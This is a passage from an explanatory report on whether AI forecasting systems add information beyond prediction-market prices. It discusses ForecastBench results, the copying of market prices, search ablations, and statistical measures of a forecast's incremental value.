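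An artificial poll measures how well the model has learned which kinds of people vote for which party. It can be accurate for groups with stable habits and still miss a swing that began after the training data ended. Its accuracy also depends on knowing who will turn out. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that polling many models can't replace polling real people, and that simulations are most reliable when they draw on real answers from the same survey. The lack of disagreement in the simulated economic panels also suggests that a larger artificial sample would not make the poll more accurate.

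Forecasting an election is easier for a model that can read the polls. If a candidate leads the polling average by m points, and such averages typically miss the final margin by σ points, the chance of winning is roughly

P(win) = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 2 points with a typical error of 4 gives a 69% chance. A model that finds the polls and answers 69% has done a sensible calculation, but anyone else with the same polls could do it too. To show an independent signal, it would have to be more accurate than this formula and than the market price on the same day.

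Good comparisons of this kind are lacking, and individual cases are not enough. The New York forecast that FutureSearch examined, for instance, was about turnout, not who would win. A convincing test would record the model's probability, the polling average and the market price for each race at the same moment, and keep the model's searches so that readers could see which polls it had found. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offered hundreds of races on one day. But polls often miss in the same direction everywhere, so a model that happened to lean the right way could come out ahead by luck, as in the election example from Paleka and colleagues. The test would need to cover several elections to separate skill from luck.

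### Why beating pundits proves little

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the standard study of how well commentators predict. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as a government keeping, gaining or losing power. On average, their forecasts were little or no more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extend recent trends. Those who appeared most in the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

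Commentators attract more attention by predicting upheaval than by predicting that little will change. Suppose that dramatic events happen 25% of the time. A pundit who always gives them an 80% chance will have an average Brier score of 0.49, where lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% will score 0.25, and one who always answers 25%, the base rate, will score 0.19. A language model can therefore beat the pundit by a wide margin with no insight into any particular event, as long as it has learned how often such events happen and avoids overconfidence.

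Tetlock's experts also faced a stricter test than pundits do in public, because they had to give probabilities. A columnist can write that a coalition "may well collapse" and claim to have been right either way. To compare a model with that columnist, researchers would have to turn the phrase into a probability, and the result would depend heavily on whether they chose 40% or 70%.

There is no good direct comparison of current models with named commentators on the same questions and dates. Indirect evidence suggests that the models would be more accurate, since they now score about as well as superforecasters, though mostly on shorter-term questions than those in Tetlock's study of experts. But a model could be more accurate than most pundits just by repeating the average of their views. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the model with the average of the commentators' forecasts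 as well as with each individual.

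## Copying market prices

Prediction markets continuously publish a consensus forecast as a price, whereas commentators rarely put their average view into a number. ForecastBench's organisers include the market price in the prompt for many models. The benchmark's results therefore show how well a forecaster can score by repeating that price, and whether any forecaster does better.

### The freeze value

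ForecastBench takes its market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In September 2025 the questions included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. Karger and colleagues favour heavily traded questions because these tend to be better.

The organisers assemble each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people as well. On that day they record the price of every market question, called the freeze value. AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so the prices are nine days old by then.

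Models on the Tournament board can use the freeze value, but those on the Baseline board can't. A third board gives preliminary rankings based only on dataset questions, so market prices don't affect it. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline board, which would remove the public ranking of models that can't use market prices.

Even a price this old can be hard to beat. In the first round, in 2024, the best model overall had freeze values in its prompt and scored 0.109 on the market questions (lower is better). Alur and colleagues calculated that it would have scored 0.096 by submitting those values unchanged. The best score any model achieved on the market questions was also 0.096.

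Under the original rules, a model could have done well by not answering. If it skipped a market question, the organisers filled in the crowd's forecast from the due date, which was newer than the freeze value. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the markets' websites. The organisers now enter 50% for missing forecasts and list only models that answer at least 95% of the questions.

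### GPT-4.5's shortcut

In the October 2025 Tournament results, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on market questions, even though it dated from February and several newer models had joined since. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the freeze values in its prompt. It submitted the exact freeze value on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the freeze value by a median of half a percentage point.

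The correlation alone would leave room for some independent adjustment. Suppose that prices vary across questions with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and a model adds random changes of its own with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices is then

35 / √(35² + s²),

which equals 0.994 when s is about 4 points. A model could therefore move many forecasts by several points and still have this correlation. The small median distance is stronger evidence of copying, because it means that GPT-4.5 hardly moved at all on half of the questions.

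Exact matches are most informative when the price is an unusual number. Two careful forecasters might both give a 1% chance to a human landing on Mars by 2030, but would rarely both give 37% on a contested election. Bastani and colleagues don't break down the 26 matches by price.

They answer that models were also improving without prices. On the Baseline board, the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the Tournament board. Copying could explain the slower rate on the Tournament board, because the score of a model that copies prices depends on the traders' accuracy rather than the model's own forecasting ability.

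Bastani and colleagues also point out that the freeze value GPT-4.5 was copying is usually less accurate than the market price on the day of submission, which a model with search could look up. If models start to do this without instructions, hiding the freeze value will no longer ensure that they forecast without a price.

### The parity claim and the reply

The Forecasting Research Institute based its parity claim of July 16, 2026, on tests of whether each AI system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

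A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also warned that the rankings could change as more questions resolved. When Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, the institute's more cautious post was one of his two sources.

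The same post reported that Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute thinks answering these questions often takes judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replied eight days later. It objected to the age of the human scores and argued that some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also complained that the institute hadn't mentioned the GPT-4.5 finding, and wrote that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

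In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had criticised how the institute collected the human forecasts. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, while Good Judgment assigns at least 16 to even a basic commission and lets them work in teams. This suggests that the benchmark underestimates superforecasters' best performance. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

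The age of the human forecasts matters because superforecasters and current AI systems have answered different questions. The organisers compare them by how far each forecaster beat the market on the questions they answered. The comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, for example, the AI systems faced the harder task.

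### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment's main outside evidence is a test that the *Financial Times* published the same month. By the company's account, the newspaper compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. This was a backtest, so it used controls based on the model's knowledge cutoff to keep the model from seeing the outcomes.

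The AI only matched the market, and it cited market-based trackers in its explanation for the April 2026 meeting. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it said it started its forecast from Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet recognise where the market was wrong and improve on it.

Good Judgment cites the superforecasters' better record on such decisions, which suggests that the market left some room for improvement. But the Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so the AI test could have covered only about 14 decisions, and traders are often nearly certain of the result by the week of the meeting. With so few decisions, a small advantage or disadvantage for the AI would be hard to detect.

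The system also did not repeat the market price every time. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the AI's probability of a cut fell below 90%, lower than the market's, then moved back into line. This was a move in the wrong direction. A failed attempt to improve on a consensus is different from copying it, although both can produce about the same score as the market.

### The copier line

How well would a pure copier do on ForecastBench? In August 2026 Dominus, a pseudonymous author, worked this out from the benchmark's own scoring rule. For each market question, the organisers subtract the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. If d is the average difference, the Brier Index is

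100 × (1 − √(C + d)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. On August 11, C was 0.0769. Someone who submitted the due-date price on every question would have a d of zero and an index of 72.26. The freeze value is less accurate than the due-date price by an average of 0.0076, so someone who copied it would score 70.93. Dominus calls these scores copier lines.

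| Forecaster | Average Brier score relative to the due-date price | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copier of the freeze value | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

On these questions, repeating the market price given in the prompt earns an index of 70.93, while an uninformed guess earns 50. A forecaster with an index of 70 therefore did slightly worse than the market price. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below 70.93.

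Dominus also tested whether the differences from the market could be due to chance. For each of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of the questions, with replacement, and recalculated the average difference for each sample. Some of 527 tests would look significant by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After this correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

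Dominus describes the 442 forecasters as losing to the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the due-date price, which is newer. A forecaster who copied every freeze value would trail the due-date price and, over enough questions, be counted among the 442. Some of them may therefore have matched the price in their prompt, or slightly beaten it. The comparison with the 70.93 line avoids this problem but has no significance test.

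Two forecasters came close to beating the market: Cassi's system, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two results without the correction because others had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already led the leaderboard. A lucky run would also have put it there, and the August analysis probably reused many of the same questions.

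The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, since it rests on only 57 questions. But if either result holds up, copying alone can't explain it, because even a forecaster who copied every market price on the due date would have scored three to four points less. This partly answers Good Judgment's question about the top systems. Cassi's system may well start from the market price, but repeating that price would not have earned its score.

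Index scores also depend on when they are calculated. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.31 at that time, slightly more than the best AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although it was based on the same 2024 forecasts and they had beaten the market by the same margin. The market's average error, C, had risen by 37% as the pool of resolved questions changed, which lowered every index.

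Dominus found another complication in comparing people with AI systems on different questions. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Even someone who always answers 50% does relatively well on those questions, so doing well on them doesn't require insight. If the superforecasters had received more of them, that would have inflated their margin. When Dominus adjusted for the mix of prices, the margin rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

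### Why resemblance doesn't reveal the method

Many forecasts on the leaderboard are close to market prices. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine had one above 0.99. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Dominus counts such forecasts as "copied" but warns that the label describes only how close the numbers are, not how the forecaster got them.

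A forecast that matches the market price may be based on the freeze value, a newer price or other evidence. On many of these questions, a model can easily match the price without seeing it, because about half have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so readers can't check which source their forecasts used.

A system can also copy a market price without submitting the same number. Suppose it takes a price of 80% and applies the Platt scaling that Alur and colleagues use to make cautious forecasts more extreme. It will submit 92%, which is 12 points higher, although the price is its only information about the event. It might even outscore the market if traders had been too cautious. The distance between a forecast and the price therefore doesn't prove whether the system copied the price or did independent research.

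### The same models with and without the price

The organisers run each of their own models twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value in the prompt and once without it. Because only the prompt changes, the difference in scores measures the effect of the price. In 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs, Dominus found that the price improved the Brier Index by a median of 15.66 points and helped in 29 of the 30 runs.

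Without the market price, the models' median index was 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price, it rose to 68.1, still below the 70.93 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. The equivalent Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.235 without the price, 0.102 with it, and 0.085 for pure copying. The models evidently relied on the price, but their changes to it made the forecasts less accurate on average.

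This result applies to the organisers' own models, which Bastani and colleagues describe as using basic prompts without access to news. A model with no information newer than its training data has little basis for correcting last week's price. Outside teams' systems can search, but nobody has run the same comparison on them, with and without the price.

### What search adds

Alur and colleagues separated the effects of search and market prices by running their system with both, with each alone, and with neither. They used the 76 market questions from ForecastBench's 2024 round and blocked the largest prediction markets' websites so the system could not look up a withheld price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* uses the same safeguard in some of its tests. The table gives the Brier scores.

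| | Without the market price | With the market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the system did worse than the price even when the price was in its prompt, as did the organisers' own models. With search, it beat the price without seeing it, and did better still when it had both. A system that only copied the price would have scored 0.096, so on these questions search must have supplied information that the price in the prompt did not.

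Search improved the system's score by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it. If search had mainly helped the system rediscover what traders already knew, the improvement should have shrunk much more once the system had the price. It may have shrunk so little partly because the system used the price poorly without search, which left more room for search to improve the score.

Alur and colleagues emphasise that adding the market price to a system without search closed about 42% of the gap to the system with search. They conclude that a price can stand in for some of the news, which may explain why earlier studies that put prices in the prompt found little benefit from search.

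Seeing the market odds or the outcomes could explain some of the gain. Blocking the markets' websites doesn't remove news articles that quote the odds. The test used questions that had already been resolved, so search may also have revealed some outcomes. Alur and colleagues had another model look for such leaks, and their scores on the full benchmark barely changed when they removed the forecasts it flagged. But a manual check of 502 search results found 25 leaks, and the model had caught only 16 of them.

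Search may also have found news more recent than the price. Traders had about ten more days of news by the due date, and in Dominus's larger sample this improved the market's score by 0.0076. An improvement of that size would account for about two-thirds of the system's 0.011 advantage over the price when it had search alone, but only about a third of its 0.021 advantage when it had both search and the price. With just 76 questions, chance could explain some of the rest.

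A later comparison found a much smaller advantage. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested four systems that had access to search and the market price, using 200 market questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. Submitting the market price scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, and an earlier version of Cassi's system scored 82.0. On the one round each entered, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.9 points below the market price and Foresight-32B scored 0.6 points below it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

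Murphy's own system keeps a running record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. When it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro without this record, it scored 78.9, worse than the market price it had been given. With the record it scored 84.2. Adding the record slightly lowered GPT-5.4's score, from 80.4 to 79.8. Gemini's forecasts also varied much less from run to run with the record. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped one model and not the other, but the results show that when two systems have the same price and search tools, one can score better than the market and the other worse.

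In the main comparison, which combined runs differently, Murphy's system scored 2.3 points above the market price, but this lead was not statistically significant either. On the 100 second-round questions, its lead was 5.1 points. That was larger than the superforecasters' lead over the copier line, but it could also have been due to chance.

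## How to measure what a forecast adds to a market price

A forecaster can score worse than a market price and still know something that traders don't. Suppose a market prices 100 questions at 70% each, and 70 of them resolve to yes. A forecaster who copies the price every time gets a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.210 (lower is better). An analyst who hasn't seen the prices gives 99% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve to yes, and 20% to the other 50, of which 25 do. The analyst's score is worse, at about 0.219, even though the analyst  separated a group that resolved to yes 90% of the time from one that did so 50% of the time, and the market priced both groups the same.

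But the analyst distinguished between questions that traders priced identically. Events the analyst put at 99% happened 90% of the time, and events the analyst put at 20% happened 50% of the time. Anyone who learned to replace the analyst's forecasts with those frequencies would score 0.170, far better than the market.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) distinguishes two measures. "Replacement advantage" is the improvement from using a forecast instead of the price, and "combination value" is the improvement from using both. The analyst in this example has no replacement advantage but a lot of combination value.

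### Subtracting one score from the other

The simplest comparison subtracts the forecaster's score from the price's. If g is the price, f the forecast and y the outcome, the difference on one question is (g − y)² − (f − y)². Averaged over all questions, this becomes

average difference = Brier score of the price − Brier score of the forecaster.

When all forecasters answer the same questions, the first term is the same for everyone, so ranking them by how far they beat the market gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The copier's difference is 0 and the analyst's is −0.009.

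A leaderboard built this way can reward forecasts for staying close to the market price, even though it appears to rank independent insight. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, GPT-4o ranked first on this measure among 130 combinations of model and prompt from ForecastBench's 2024 round. Fourteen of the top 15 prompts, including GPT-4o's, contained the market price.

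The sign of the difference is still useful, because a positive number means the forecaster beat the market. Subtraction also lets ForecastBench compare forecasters who answered different questions, but it doesn't measure what their forecasts would add to the market price.

### The encompassing regression

Economists have a more direct test, which fits the outcomes to both forecasts at once. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, write it as

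y = α + β₁g + β₂f + error.

If β₂ is zero, the forecast does not help predict the outcome once the price is in the equation, and economists say the price "encompasses" the forecast. A positive β₂ means that the forecast contains information the price lacks.

For yes-or-no events, researchers often use log-odds instead, so that the fitted values stay between 0 and 1:

P(y = 1) = Λ(β₀ + β₁z_g + β₂z_f),

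where z_g and z_f are the log-odds of the price and the forecast, and Λ converts log-odds back into a probability. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers first cap the forecasts, for example at 0.1% and 99.9%.

The analyst's two forecasts have log-odds of 4.60 and −1.39, which are 5.98 apart. The true frequencies, 90% and 50%, have log-odds of 2.20 and 0, which are 2.20 apart. The regression therefore shrinks the analyst's spread by a factor β₂ of 2.20/5.98, or 0.37. The price never varies in this example, so its term merges with the constant β₀.

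Real prices vary, and good forecasts tend to rise and fall with them. When the two are nearly identical, the regression has little basis for separating their effects, a problem called collinearity. If a forecast matches the price on 95 questions out of 100, the other five largely determine β₂, and a few different outcomes could change it greatly.

The coefficient β₂ is therefore a poor way to rank forecasters. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* split each round's questions into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 when based on β₂ and 0.87 when based on Brier scores. β₂ also fell when models saw the price. The paper attributes the fall to collinearity rather than to a loss of information, because the forecasts improved the overall fit by about as much as they did when models didn't see the price.

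### The best weight in an average

A forecast's contribution is easier to picture as its weight in an average with the price:

h = (1 − w)g + wf.

Alur and colleagues look for the w between 0 and 1 that gives h the lowest Brier score. Tiwari and colleagues derive the answer without that restriction. Let d = f − g be the disagreement between forecast and price, and e = g − y the price's error. The error of the average is then e + wd, and its mean square is

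E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²].

This is lowest at

w = −E[de] / E[d²],

and the improvement over the price alone is

(E[de])² / E[d²].

A forecast gets a positive weight only if it tends to lie below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. A large disagreement with the price isn't enough. The weight can even be negative if the forecaster is so reliably wrong that adjusting the price in the opposite direction makes it more accurate.

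In the first group, the analyst is 29 points above a price that is 20 points too low. In the second, the analyst is 50 points below a price that is 20 points too high. E[de] is therefore −0.079 and E[d²] is 0.167, so the best weight on the analyst is 0.47. The average with that weight scores 0.173, an improvement of 0.037 over the market.

| Forecast | Group with 45 of 50 yes | Group with 25 of 50 yes | Brier score | Incremental log-likelihood (nats) |
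|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0 |
| Analyst | 99% | 20% | 0.219 | 0.102 |
| Best average of the two | 84% | 46% | 0.173 | 0.102 |
| Analyst after recalibration | 90% | 50% | 0.170 | 0.102 |

A forecast can get a large weight without containing any information about the events. Suppose half of a market's prices are 90%, for events that happen 70% of the time, and half are 10%, for events that happen 30% of the time. A forecast of 50% on every question contains no information, but the best weighted average of the forecast and the price gives the forecast a weight of one half. This moves the exaggerated prices to 70% and 30% and improves the score from 0.25 to 0.21.

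Clements and Harvey show that the problem comes from forcing the two weights to add up to 1. In their unrestricted regression, the coefficient on the price can shrink by itself, so the constant 50% forecast has nothing to add. Tiwari and colleagues deal with this by recalibrating the price using earlier outcomes and comparing the combination with the recalibrated price. Clements and Harvey later found, in *Combining probability forecasts* (2011), that the result of an encompassing test can also depend on how the forecasts are combined.

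### Incremental log-likelihood

Collinearity makes it hard to say which of two inputs deserves the credit, but it does much less harm to a measure of how well they fit together. The incremental log-likelihood uses this. Researchers fit the log-odds regression twice, once with the price alone and once with the forecast added, and compare how much probability each version gives to what happened:

ΔLL = (1/N) × [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price alone)].

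LL is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, and N is the number of questions. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm.

With the price alone, the best fit in the example is 70% for every question, and the average log-likelihood is −0.611. With the analyst's forecasts added, the fit is 90% for one group and 50% for the other, and the average log-likelihood rises by 0.102 nats to −0.509. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rises from 54% to 60%.

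The analyst's own logarithmic score is −0.693, about the same as answering 50% every time. The regression can still extract a lot of information from these forecasts because it recalibrates them. The analyst's only mistake was to put the two groups 79 percentage points apart when the real difference was 40.

This is also why the last column of the table has the same number for the analyst, the average and the recalibrated forecast. If the analyst had seen the price and moved halfway towards it, the Brier score would have improved from 0.219 to 0.173, but the incremental log-likelihood would still have been 0.102, because the analyst would have learned nothing new about which events were more likely.

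The measure doesn't penalise overconfidence, so a forecast with a high value may still be unreliable if used without adjustment. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* recommends reporting the measure alongside the Brier score, which penalises miscalibration.

### Small samples and held-out questions

Adding any variable to a regression improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the variable is random. If a forecast adds nothing to the market price, 2N × ΔLL follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the expected value of ΔLL is 1/(2N) rather than zero.

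With 100 questions, the bias is 0.005 nats, and subtracting it reduces the analyst's contribution from 0.102 to 0.097. The analyst's 2N × ΔLL is 20.3. If the questions were independent, chance would produce a value that high less than once in 100,000 tries. If all 50 questions in a group depended on the same election, the result would be much weaker evidence that the analyst adds information to the price.

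The bias is about 0.018 nats for a forecaster who answers only 28 questions and 0.002 for one who answers 250. A ForecastBench round had about 250 resolved market questions in 2024–25 but has between 40 and 100 in 2026, so without a correction the newest models would look better than they are. Subtracting 1/(2N) corrects the bias only approximately, and the approximation is least reliable in small samples, where the bias is largest.

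Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on questions they didn't use for fitting. In cross-fitting, they fit both regressions on half of the questions, measure the gain on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two gains. A useless forecast will then tend to show a gain of zero or slightly below. Alur and colleagues use a leave-one-out version for their weighted average, setting the weight from all questions but one and scoring the average on the question left out.

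Both methods ignore the order of events, so a question from May can help set the weight for one from March. Tiwari and colleagues replay their questions in date order and fit each combination only to outcomes known at the time. This is closest to what a user could have done, since nobody could have known on the first day that the analyst's 99% should be read as 90%.

Held-out questions don't help much when there are few of them. When Alur and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 76 ForecastBench market questions, the 95% interval for the AI system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1. Incremental log-likelihood is even less reliable than β₂ for ranking individual models, and its scores on the two halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.09. It works better for groups, where researchers can pool thousands of forecasts.

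### Bias, information and noise

Splitting the analyst's score into parts helps explain how useful forecasts can score badly. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster estimates the chance of two heads. A forecaster with no information always answers 25%. One who learns the first result answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information. A forecaster who mistakes the flip of an unrelated coin for the first result gives the same two answers just as often, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is noise.

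On the scale of probabilities, the three parts are

- bias = average forecast − share of events that happen
- information = Cov(f, y), the covariance of forecasts and outcomes
- noise = Var(f) − Cov(f, y), the remaining variation in the forecasts.

Expanding the Brier score in these terms gives

Brier score = Var(y) + bias² + noise − information.

In the example, the copier has no bias, no noise and no information about which of the 100 events will happen, so its score is just Var(y), or 0.210. The analyst's score is 0.210 + 0.011 + 0.077 − 0.079, or 0.219. The analyst's information lowers the score by 0.079, but the excessive spread between the two groups raises it by 0.077, and the slightly low average forecast raises it by another 0.011.

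Satopää and colleagues' full model uses a hidden, normally distributed scale instead of raw probabilities. It also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and the model could not separate the parts. Applying the model to a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters had improved accuracy mostly by reducing noise.

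"Information" in this model means information about the outcome, whether or not the market already has it. It equals the analyst's contribution here only because all the prices are the same. On ordinary questions, someone who copied a good market would have plenty of it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, isolate the AI's own contribution by removing the part of its forecast that the human forecast predicts:

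r = f − [Cov(g, f) / Var(g)] × g,

with g now standing for the human forecast. If the remainder r correlates with the outcome, the AI adds something.

Byun and Wilder also show that added information can be hard to use. A person who knows from a long record how r relates to outcomes can always benefit from it. Someone who knows only that the AI is somewhat accurate is guaranteed to benefit if its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, as Byun and Wilder found in real forecasting data, that guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person.

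### What a positive result leaves open

All these tests use only prices, forecasts and outcomes, so they can't show where the added information came from. Suppose the analyst's first group is all sports questions and the second is all politics questions, and traders on this market always underprice sports and overprice politics. A rule that assigned 99% to every sports question and 20% to every politics question would add the same 0.102 nats without using any information about the individual events.

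Markets have known biases of this kind, such as traders' tendency to overpay for long shots. The regression corrects part of this by recalibrating the price, but it can't remove a bias confined to one topic unless the equation includes that topic. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* tried to use a separately recalibrated price for its human forecasts. With only one round of questions, the recalibration added so much noise to the price that even models with almost no information to add seemed to add 0.05 nats.

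A forecast can also seem to add information to a market price because it was made later. News that came out in between will count as added information, just as a newer price would add information to ForecastBench's freeze value.

A forecast can also help by averaging out noise in the price. In a thinly traded market, one impatient buyer can move the price by several points. A second estimate based on the same public facts would have different random errors, so combining the two would improve accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A better score from combining an AI forecast with a price therefore doesn't prove that the AI found a fact or an argument that traders had missed.

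Some questions resolve according to a later market price or crowd forecast, so the forecaster may only be predicting a change in opinion. In a backtest, the outcome may also be in the model's training data.

### Narrowing down the source

Matching the times of the forecast and the price rules out the simplest of these explanations. Tiwari and colleagues use the latest price recorded at or before the time of each forecast. Their models couldn't search and had knowledge cutoffs at least 31 days before the forecast date. Unless some outcomes leaked into training, anything these models added can't have come from getting news sooner than traders, though it could have come from general knowledge that traders neglected or from averaging out noise.

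A system with search may retrieve an article minutes before traders react to it, so comparing its forecast with a market price from the same time isn't enough. A stricter test would limit the system to articles made public at least a day before the market price used for comparison.

Researchers can also record the forecast and the market price repeatedly and see which one moves towards the other. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) did this with five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities and the leading public weather forecast. From one update to the next, the public forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it, so the market usually reflected the information first. If prices kept drifting towards an AI's earlier forecasts, it would suggest that the AI had picked up information before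 traders did, though it might only have been faster than they were, without having better judgement.

How a model compares with the market also depends on when the forecast is made, which a single average over all dates would hide. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), several models were more accurate than the market long before the outcome, but the market was more accurate near the end, when it absorbed breaking news faster. *TimeSeek* took forecasts at five points between a market's opening and its close and found a similar pattern. It suggests that early prices may reflect few trades, which would leave more public information for a model to find.

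Withholding the market price from a model makes it harder for the model to copy it. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) criticises a common design in football forecasting, in which a model is given the bookmakers' odds and then credited for coming close to their accuracy. A model that starts with the odds and does worse than them is losing information. If a system can search the web, withholding the price also means blocking market websites, as Alur and colleagues did.

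When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the market price, the models' own scores improved, but the combination value fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 Brier points. In theory, averaging a model's own view with the price needn't cause such a fall, because the regression can undo the averaging, as with the analyst who moved halfway. The models apparently lost some of their own information along with their errors. A developer who wants the best single forecast might therefore show the price, while a researcher measuring independent signal should hide it.

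Scoring only the questions on which forecast and price disagree keeps a small contribution from being averaged away over the many questions on which they agree. If the analyst answered 900 more questions by repeating the price, the improvement from the best average would fall from 0.037 to 0.004 per question, although the analyst's weight would still be 0.47. Researchers need to choose the minimum gap before they see the outcomes, or they could pick the one that makes the model look best. Scoring only large gaps also tends to pick out the forecaster's worst mistakes, so a poor result there doesn't rule out useful information in smaller disagreements.

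Counting who was right in these disagreements can mislead, because a low win rate can still reflect some information, as with the Kalshi bets that Gu and colleagues studied. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 forecasts. In 81 of them, the price was above 90% or below 10%. The model won only 19.8% of those 81, and its Brier score on them was far worse than the market's. But when a price is that extreme, a forecast can differ from it by 20 points only in the direction of the unlikely outcome, so the model would have won less than 10% of the time if the prices had been right. The extra wins may reflect real information that the model exaggerated, as the analyst did. They may also be luck, since up to five of the forecasts could come from the same market and share one outcome.

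## What AI forecasts have been found to add to market prices

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint, is the largest measurement to date of what AI forecasts add to market prices, and it found that they add almost nothing. It analyzed 370,972 forecasts on resolved market questions, made by 342 combinations of model and prompt in 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. The measure was incremental log-likelihood, the gain in fit from adding a forecast to the price. After a correction for small samples, the models added 0.0012 nats on average. Superforecasters added 0.091 nats in the one round with human data.

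If the price alone gives the typical outcome a 70% probability, a gain of 0.0012 nats raises the probability to 70.1%, and a gain of 0.091 nats to 76.7%. Other studies have found larger contributions from AI, mostly from systems that do research or receive specialised evidence.

### Models with little or no news

Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems, so it has some reason to welcome a poor result for general-purpose models. But the forecasts are public, and it has released its code.

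The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series, and their contribution did not rise over the two years. The estimated trend was −0.004 nats a year, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to −0.002, and models released in 2026 averaged −0.0024 nats. Adding a forecast to the regression can't worsen its fit to the same data, so an average below zero must come from the correction or from chance. The newest models were also tested in the smallest rounds, and all the models in a round answer the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes affect them all. The negative trend is therefore poor evidence of a decline.

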